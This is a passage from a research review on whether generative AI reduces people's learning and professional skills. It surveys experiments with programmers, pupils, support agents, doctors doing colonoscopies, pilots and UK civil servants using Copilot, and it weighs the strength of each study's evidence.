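|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
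| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. The two people with the highest scores had let the assistant write their code, so a manager looking only at the code might not have been able to tell them apart from the four who delegated everything. The people who kept asking the assistant to check and fix things took the longest and learned the least.

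These groups are tiny, and people sorted themselves into them. A bored participant might have delegated the work and also ignored the quiz material, and one who was already lost would have needed more help with debugging. The experiment is much stronger evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average than it is for any advice about how to use the assistant.

### Whether the missing knowledge matters

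Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise what AI writes. They left out questions that required people to write code, since AI or a web search can easily fix slips in syntax. These choices partly address the objection that a programmer who will always have AI may not need to understand Trio very well. Someone who does poorly on the quiz without AI may also struggle to check AI's work.

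That reply holds as long as the AI makes mistakes it can't find by itself. An agent in late 2026 can run a timer program, see the error and fix it, so nobody may need to understand this library. The reply is harder to dismiss for a large system where the code runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but points out that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code. Faster workers also complete more tasks, so they might learn more overall. If the quiz scores (50% with AI, 67% without) roughly reflect learning per task, people with AI learn about three-quarters as much from each task and would need to complete about a third more tasks to learn the same amount.

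In this experiment, the participants who used AI weren't reliably faster. Goedecke attributes that to the many who retyped the AI's code by hand, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster. If that means they took 25% less time, they could do a third more tasks and learn about as much overall as those who worked without AI. An agent would save far more time, but the user might learn almost nothing from each task. Goedecke doesn't claim to know the net effect, but suspects that there is no real substitute for working through code by hand.

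### Pupils who practised with GPT-4

The same pattern appeared in a school experiment. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 high-school pupils who were given different kinds of help with mathematics practice. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils were in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, and the experiment took up four 90-minute sessions.

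One group of pupils had only textbooks and notes, a second had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away solutions. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. After the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The tutor largely prevented this loss.

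Suppose that pupils without AI score 30 points in both practice and the exam. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot would score about 44 in practice and then 25 in the exam, and pupils with the guided tutor about 68 and then 30. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think that pupils were learning more mathematics with either tool than without AI, and the most with the guided tutor.

According to The Hechinger Report, pupils often asked the chatbot for the answer, and its mistakes may also have contributed to the lower scores. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but they would not make pupils less likely to ask for the answer. The guided tutor avoided both problems, yet its pupils scored only as well as classmates who had practised on their own.

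Bastani also worked on a three-month study of chess clubs that compared two ways of providing AI help. Players who could ask for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got it only when the system controlled the timing improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. INSEAD Knowledge reports that beginners and advanced players both relied on the help too much, and that even the most motivated players learned less when they controlled it. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to make people limit their use of AI.

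### Giving up sooner

People may do worse after losing AI both because they know less and because they try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people recruited online solved a series of problems. Half had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

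| Final three problems | Solved, AI earlier | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still qualify by copying from GPT-5. The AI group therefore kept weak participants who would have been excluded from the other group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading experiment.

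In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI. The few who had access but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no access. A chatbot they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably stronger or keener to begin with, even though the groups had performed similarly on the three easy questions at the start.

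The 6-point loss is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not. The group without AI had just worked through 11 problems by hand, whereas many AI users had hardly practised, so the gap may reflect warm-up rather than harm to anyone's arithmetic from 15 minutes with GPT-5. Some AI users may also have been annoyed at losing the tool, and they had no money at stake to motivate them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted to the next day.

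Tests like these also depend on people obeying the rules. In two of the pilots for the Trio experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could record screens. If some people in the comparison group of an online experiment secretly use AI on the final problems, their scores rise and AI looks more harmful to learning than it is.

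### Logic puzzles and the price of help

If help harms learning because it is too easy to get, deducting more points for using it should protect learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 graduates, who arranged six objects in order according to five rules. After a first round without help, participants were randomly assigned to have either no hints or the option of hints at a deduction of 0.1 or 0.18 points each. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each hint revealed where one object belonged and came from a simulated AI that was always right. Everyone then did a final round without hints.

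All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. This order would fit the idea that easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak because even the largest gap, between cheap hints and none, was not statistically significant. In the final round, people who had had cheap hints were as accurate as the others but slower, taking about 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had hints.

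The study's more striking results come from comparisons in which people were not randomly assigned. People who worked alone for longer before asking for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they bought was unrelated to improvement once Wu and colleagues adjusted for starting ability. That fits the results with Trio, where people could ask the assistant many questions and still learn. Those who waited longer may also have done so because they were getting the hang of the puzzles and felt less need to ask.

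Employers who hire or promote people based on AI-assisted work may misjudge how well those people would do without it. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle round to predict scores in the last, their predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for those who hadn't.

### Support agents during an outage

Other people have become better at doing their work alone after doing it with AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the software company they worked for introduced a tool built on GPT-3. During each chat, it suggested replies and pages of documentation, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving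 extra weight to those of the best agents.

Two trainers taught agents in small groups to use the tool, so teammates got it at different times. This let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with those who didn't yet, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and time in the job. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the result, but estimates based on when each team started showed gains at least as large.

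Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the tool. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. The quality of the most skilled agents' chats fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

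All of that could be dependence on the tool, but outages let the researchers check. The tool occasionally broke down for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, and agents had to work without suggestions. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before agents had the tool when it was working, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. The improvement was small in outages that came a month after an agent got the tool and larger after three months, as one would expect if people were gradually learning. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept their speed during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement.

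Agents appeared to work faster during outages than with the tool, but that difference is doubtful. Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers who wrote in at those times may have had simpler problems. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, so they don't know whether agents solved as many problems. Still, if agents had merely been relying on the tool, their chats should have become longer when it failed, and there was no sign of that.

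### Learning from the AI's examples

Randomised experiments have also found learning gains, so the agents' results are not unique to one company. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

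People who practised with AI typed much less and reported less effort than those who practised alone, yet their final letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. The advantage was just as large a day later. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected practising alone to work better than practising with AI.

In a second experiment, the AI tool taught people slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience did, judging by scores for the final letters. In a third, people who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter, with no further practice, improved as much as those who used the tool.

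The scoring somewhat favoured the AI, because graders marked letters on how well they followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When other people chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, they picked those who had practised with AI 54% of the time and those who had practised alone 50% of the time. The AI group did no better than people who had worked with an editor. Writing a cover letter to a formula is also much easier to learn than statistics.

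Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used harder material. They gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, with or without GPT-4o. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored about 6 percentage points higher, and the advantage remained a week later. These students had spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. Only 16% used AI to draft text, while 44% used it to explain difficult ideas. They also broke the test rules more often, so cheating may account for some of the gain.

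Worked solutions from an AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, found that scores rose by 17% among people who got ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems and by about 2% among those who got no help.

### Who learns well alone with AI

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the exam, and the group without AI scored 48%. But 20 people dropped out of the group without AI and only nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

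Students with good grades or more prior knowledge did not gain detectably more from ChatGPT than others. Gains depended instead on skill at using AI, which Anand and Idan define as asking precise questions, checking the answers and following up. Beginners gained the most if they had this skill and much less if they didn't. The paper describes the skill as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from students' behaviour in another, so this result needs repeating.

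Beginners who studied with ChatGPT and no other guidance scored 38%. An extra hour a day didn't help them. Beginners who got a list of the essential topics in a sensible order averaged 45%, so the list may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference. People new to a field often don't know which questions to ask, and a single page from someone who does may help them more than another three hours with the chatbot.

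### Answers, examples and the practice they replace

The two sets of results differ partly because the AI gave people different things. A pupil who copies 7/12 from the screen gets nothing she can use on the next fraction. A job applicant whose cover letter is rewritten sees how to cut a rambling paragraph and can do the same in her next letter. The support tool likewise passed on the habits of the company's best agents.

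But people learn from a good example only if they take it in. The programmers who had GPT-4o write all their code received two correct examples of how to use Trio and learned little from them. People who looked at the AI's cover letter had nothing to do but read it. The support agents had to choose a reply and then deal with the customer's reaction. The tool made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so they also got plenty of practice on their own. BCG's consultants, who showed no sign of having learned data science from ChatGPT, had been working under time pressure to finish a task.

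It also matters what people would have learned without AI. In the cover-letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better a day later than people who hadn't practised, so the AI had no useful practice to displace. By contrast, the puzzle-solvers who never used hints nearly doubled their speed, and the programmers without AI learned from error messages, so in those cases AI took away some useful practice.

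By that reasoning, the gym manager might learn more with AI than without it. If she compared members with and without the app by hand, no error message would appear, so she could repeat the mistake every month for years. An AI that explained why regulars distort the comparison would teach her something that practice alone would not. But she would have to ask for the explanation and think about it, and she may see little reason to when she already has her report.

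All of these experiments used chatbots, hints or suggested text. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent that does the whole job to reduce learning further, because using one takes less thought than composing questions for a chatbot. Goedecke suggests that software engineers may eventually have to set aside 20% of their time to study their own code by hand, much as doctors take courses to keep up with medicine.

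## Skill loss among practising professionals

To show deskilling, researchers would need to test professionals without AI both before they start using it and after long use. They would also need to test a comparison group of similar professionals who never got the tool, because performance can fall for other reasons, such as harder cases. If the AI users' scores fell by six points and the comparison group's fell by four, AI could account for only two points of the decline.

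### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video.

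Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

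Before the AI was introduced, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Detection fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors.

### Other explanations for the drop

Every centre got the AI, so there was no comparison group, and the patients changed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones, so a five-point fall in the share of older patients would lower detection by about one point. The larger share of men would have raised it by about half a point, because men have more adenomas than women. These effects nearly cancel out, and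 the drop in detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Unmeasured differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the records don't give the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. One sign of this is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on, down from 28.4% before it arrived, whereas in randomised trials this kind of AI has raised detection by about eight points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because doctors who were used to AI did worse on the cases without it.

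Another possibility is that the doctors were tired or rushed, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, but the study didn't count screening colonoscopies. If the extra procedures replaced those, the doctors' total workload may have changed much less. Even a skilled doctor who hurries will miss growths, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera.

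Margondai and colleagues call the study a contested first signal of deskilling. They find it hard to reconcile real skill loss with the study's other results, in which the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas did not clearly fall. Those results are weaker evidence against skill loss than they seem. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though chance could explain the change. The number of advanced adenomas was almost identical (0.062 and 0.063), but these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

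Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. They told The Hospitalist that the results point to "a genuine change in behavior". Patients are worse off whether doctors have lost the ability to spot growths or have stopped looking as carefully, but a habit is probably easier to reverse.

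The study also has limited relevance to chatbots and agents, because the AI was not generative. It marked spots on a screen, and doctors still steered the camera and decided what each spot was. A lawyer who has AI draft a whole contract hands over far more of the job. She also has time to study the draft, whereas the doctor has to notice a growth as it passes.

In December 2025, the journal published letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the original paper. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials to test whether the effect is real.

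### Norway, Japan and the United States

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory test.

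| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well at the end as at the beginning. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, but the margin of error includes a final rate as low as about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

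Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A Japanese hospital provides a partial test of this idea, because it put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and doctors worked in both kinds. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. This counts against the temporary explanation, but the result comes from a single hospital, and ordinary improvement over the three years could have masked a loss.

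The Japanese results also raise doubts about the detection rate as a measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about them, points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady or even rise while she became worse at finding dangerous growths.

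The largest study had a comparison group but did not test for skill loss. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers 139 American hospitals and clinics for military veterans, 42 of which got AI early. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those 42 and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers say that possible deskilling "remains undetermined". They could test for it by comparing the trend in colonoscopies done without AI at the 42 sites with the trend at the other 97, if they could identify those colonoscopies.

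### Patent lawyers after three months

A trial of generative AI by David Autor and colleagues comes closer to the ideal design. According to Riva and colleagues, 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms took part for three months, some of them with an AI drafting assistant. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* states that the lawyers were to draft and critique sections of patents at the start and again three months later. Raters would then grade the results without knowing who had used AI.

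AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. At the end of the study, everyone marked up a draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using the assistant did better than those who hadn't, while the juniors showed no average gain. So over about as long a period as the Polish study, experienced professionals seem to have become better at checking documents. Perhaps reviewing the assistant's drafts was good practice for people who already knew what to look for. The result doesn't show whether they could still write a patent from scratch as well as before, or what would happen after five years.

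### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so researchers have had longer to study skill loss among them. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of that research, the pilots' hand skills were largely intact, but their thinking skills had suffered. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out which instrument had failed and deciding what to do next.

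Manual flying skills can fade too. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported a simulator test in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, who can land several times a day. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible if pilots who get little practice can still control an aircraft, but less precisely. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, so age or differences between the jobs could explain part of the results.

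Pilot training rules changed mainly because of accidents. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. That November, it issued a rule that stemmed from a law Congress passed after a fatal 2009 crash near Buffalo. Since 2019, the rule has required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including departures, arrivals and flight with unreliable speed readings. When the readings are unreliable, pilots also practise diagnosis, because they have to work out which instruments to believe. Bainbridge gave similar advice for process plants in 1983.

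Office work consists mostly of the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots found hardest, so their difficulties are worrying for analysts and lawyers. But an analyst whose skills have faded usually has time to look something up or ask a colleague.

### What workers say about their own skills

Much of the evidence on generative AI is self-reported. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking if they were more confident in the AI, and more if they were more confident in themselves.

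The survey asked how much critical thinking people did, not how well they could do it if they had to, so it doesn't show that trusting AI makes people worse at thinking. Someone may also trust AI to write a routine email because it needs little thought, and she wouldn't have thought hard about it without AI either.

Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026), in *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands, including consultants, academics, engineers and civil servants. About 80% expected that generative AI could damage professional skills over time, and they thought the damage would show in meetings, where people have to answer without AI. But about 70% described ways of using AI that had left their skills largely unchanged, and few thought they depended on it too much. Some had learned from the AI's phrasing, while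 others had noticed that they were missing chances to learn. One said that colleagues now had few comments on his AI-polished work: "I only get two notes back".

Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*. AI let some of them do work outside their usual role. One built data dashboards, normally a business analyst's job, in half a day. The interviewees also spent a lot of time explaining context to the AI and testing its scripts, which managers who looked only at the fast results didn't see. One warned that people who don't grasp the fundamentals can't tell whether the AI's answer is right, and some had noticed interns who didn't seem to understand the basics. Interns lacked the basics before AI too, and the study has no earlier group to compare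 these interns with.

Self-reports can't measure skill. People may not notice a real loss, because a doctor doesn't know about the growths she missed, and an analyst who always has AI never finds out how she would do without it. People can also imagine a loss. One of the IT professionals said that going back to manual research felt bad, because a task that takes a full day by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes with AI. He might be as good at manual research as he was three years ago and feel slow only because he now compares it with using AI. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

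People can easily assume that others are the ones at risk of losing skills. In the Dutch interviews, a professional with more than 20 years' experience was not afraid of losing skills, while educators worried about students. They may be right, since well-practised skills probably last longer. But the Polish doctors had even more experience, and nobody would have known that their detection rate had dropped if researchers hadn't measured it.

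### How strong the case is

*Augmentation or erosion* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI has deskilled doctors. Margondai and colleagues contrast that study, the pilot research and the surveys with evidence that earlier technologies did little harm. One analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematics.

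These comparisons are only loosely relevant. Older people whose minds are failing may stop using computers, which would make technology look protective even if it had no effect. Calculators, as Osano pointed out, do much less of a pupil's work than generative AI can. Neither body of research tested whether experienced professionals keep skills they no longer use.

Professionals probably lose some of the skills they stop practising, as long-haul pilots did. But there is no good evidence yet that generative AI has caused such losses among experienced professionals. The patent trial points slightly the other way, though three months is too short to settle the question. The most worrying case is someone who has let an agent do nearly all of the work for several years. Few such people exist yet, because generative AI hasn't been good enough for long enough.

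### Skills worth keeping

Losing some skills is not a problem. One of the Dutch professionals said, "I don't mind if my skills deteriorate", and compared it to letting one's handwriting get worse. About half of the interviewees thought that some skills, such as routine drafting and summarising, now mattered less, and that checking and directing AI mattered more.

Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might examine more carefully the folds that can hide them. On this view, losing a skill is unsafe only if people still need it when the AI is unavailable, working badly or producing misleading results. Riva and colleagues would likewise decide which skills to protect by their strategic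 importance and the consequences of lacking them when the system fails.

An organisation deciding how much practice to pay for could start by estimating how often the tool fails and what each failure would cost if nobody had the skill. Suppose a company's accounting software fails once every five years, and each failure costs $50,000 because the accountants can't do the work by hand. That averages $10,000 a year. If 20 accountants each practise for two days a year, at $400 a day, the practice costs $16,000, which is more than it saves. Five accountants could maintain the skill for $4,000, but only if the others can wait for help. Pilots can't wait for help during a flight, so an airline needs all of them to be able to fly by hand.

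The organisation also has to ask whether people need the skill to check the tool when it seems to be working. Suppose a clinic does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 2% of them. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has dropped by six points, they miss adenomas in about six more patients among those 100. Suppose also that 1,500 of the 5,000 patients have adenomas and the AI misses them in about 150. If the doctors used to catch 60% of those cases and now catch 40%, adenomas go undetected in another 30 patients. In this invented example, the lost skill leads to five times as many missed cases when the AI is running as when it is unavailable, so a clinic that planned only for outages would overlook most of the harm.

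By these standards, hardly anyone needs to protect their handwriting, since printers seldom fail, a pen is an adequate substitute, and anyone can check a printed page. Programmers can also fairly safely forget the exact commands of a language, because the computer usually rejects a wrong one. A statistician's sense of which groups to compare is worth keeping even if AI gets most analyses right, because she would use it to notice a wrong one. If AI becomes better than she is at catching such mistakes, the argument for protecting her skill weakens.

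Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. This could harm patients if the AI works. At the American veterans' hospitals, AI raised detection by about four points, so some patients seen on a practice day would presumably leave with a growth that the AI would have caught. Practising on simulators or recorded videos would avoid that, and hospitals could show doctors the same videos every year to see whether their unaided detection was getting worse.

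## Trials and failures in government and intelligence analysis

Hospitals can measure a doctor's unaided skill with a set of recorded videos, but government departments have no test as convenient, because officials mostly produce briefings, emails and advice that nobody grades. When British departments trialled an AI assistant in late 2024, they mainly asked users how much it helped.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

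Twelve government organisations gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months. Copilot puts a language model inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams to draft text, summarise meetings and search the user's files. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of the staff reported in a survey how much time it saved them each day, choosing from options between less than five minutes and more than an hour. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) used the midpoint of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

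The UK government press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* describes the time saved as giving 1,130 people a full year back. That figure is right only if all 20,000 staff saved as much time as the 7,115 who replied, and they probably didn't. Only 2% of those who replied had never used Copilot, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the people who didn't reply saved 13 minutes a day, the average for everyone would fall to about 18 minutes.

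The officials' estimates of their savings may also be wrong. METR found that programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Officials may be better at estimating, but we can't tell from the survey. The survey may also understate savings, because it counted someone who saved two hours a day as saving one.

### A comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improves on this by including people without Copilot. The department gave licences to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. It then asked 1,716 of them, and 2,535 similar staff without licences, how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. The evaluation's main finding was that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

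The 19-minute figure is the average saving across eight separate tasks, ranging from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information, so it measures something different from the earlier 26-minute figure. The eight savings total 155 minutes, which means someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours. Few people do, but the total is still hard to reconcile with the users' own estimates. When the department asked the same users directly, only 30% reported saving more than an hour.

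The 19-minute estimate also depends on a statistical adjustment. Users reported spending 10 minutes less per task than non-users, and adjusting for their grade, age, job and health barely changed this. Adjusting for how interested they had been in AI raised the difference to 19 minutes. The department says this is because people interested in AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so an unadjusted comparison hides part of the saving. That may be right, but the department asked about people's original interest only after they had been using Copilot for months, and those who had come to like it may have remembered being more interested than they were.

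Managers and colleagues had influenced who got a licence, and many users had volunteered. Choosing users by lottery would have made most of the adjustments unnecessary. The department could also have measured quality better. It asked people how satisfied they were with their own work, and users scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but mistakes they hadn't noticed presumably wouldn't have lowered their scores.

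Australian officials reported larger savings from the same product. According to the Australian Government's *Evaluation findings*, staff in several grades saved around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches, though checking and editing the output offset some of the savings. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their work.

### Watching officials work

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) goes furthest in checking what users said. In November 2024, the department asked the holders of its 1,000 licences to keep a diary for a week. The 300 usable diaries recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, how long each task took, and the user's guess at how long it would have taken without help.

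The department also asked whether people had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, it counted the time spent as a loss. An official who spent an hour making a cartoon for a slide that would otherwise have had none would be recorded as losing an hour, rather than saving the three hours it would have taken her to draw one. With this adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and making images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

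Counting every new task as a loss is harsh, though, because some may have been worth doing, such as an analysis nobody had time for before. These tasks also matter most for judging whether AI lets people do work they otherwise couldn't, but the department didn't assess how well they were done.

In February and March 2025, researchers watched 11 officials complete assigned tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which had been produced with Copilot.

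| Task | Accuracy, with / without Copilot | Quality, with / without Copilot | Minutes, with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25 / 21 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 11 / 19 |
| Summarising two reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 13 / 42 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7.5 / 7.7 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate on the spreadsheet task, even though the diaries had recorded time savings on that kind of work. On the slide task, they were nearly eight minutes faster, but their slides were much less accurate. An official who didn't notice the errors in her slide could have truthfully recorded the time saved in her diary.

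Only three people with Copilot and three without did the spreadsheet and slide tasks, and three with and two without did the others. One slow reader could account for much of the 29-minute gap on summaries. The slide also presented results from the spreadsheet, so one mistake could have lowered both scores. The table is therefore weak evidence about Copilot, but it comes from the only part of the three British evaluations in which anyone other than the user judged the work. Those judgments supported the users' own accounts for writing but not for data analysis.

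The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The Government Digital Service asked people how much time they thought they had saved, the Department for Work and Pensions compared two groups' recollections of how long tasks took, and the Department for Business and Trade used both diaries and timed tasks. A department that saves time also doesn't necessarily get more done. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on this, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

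### Why these trials say little about expertise

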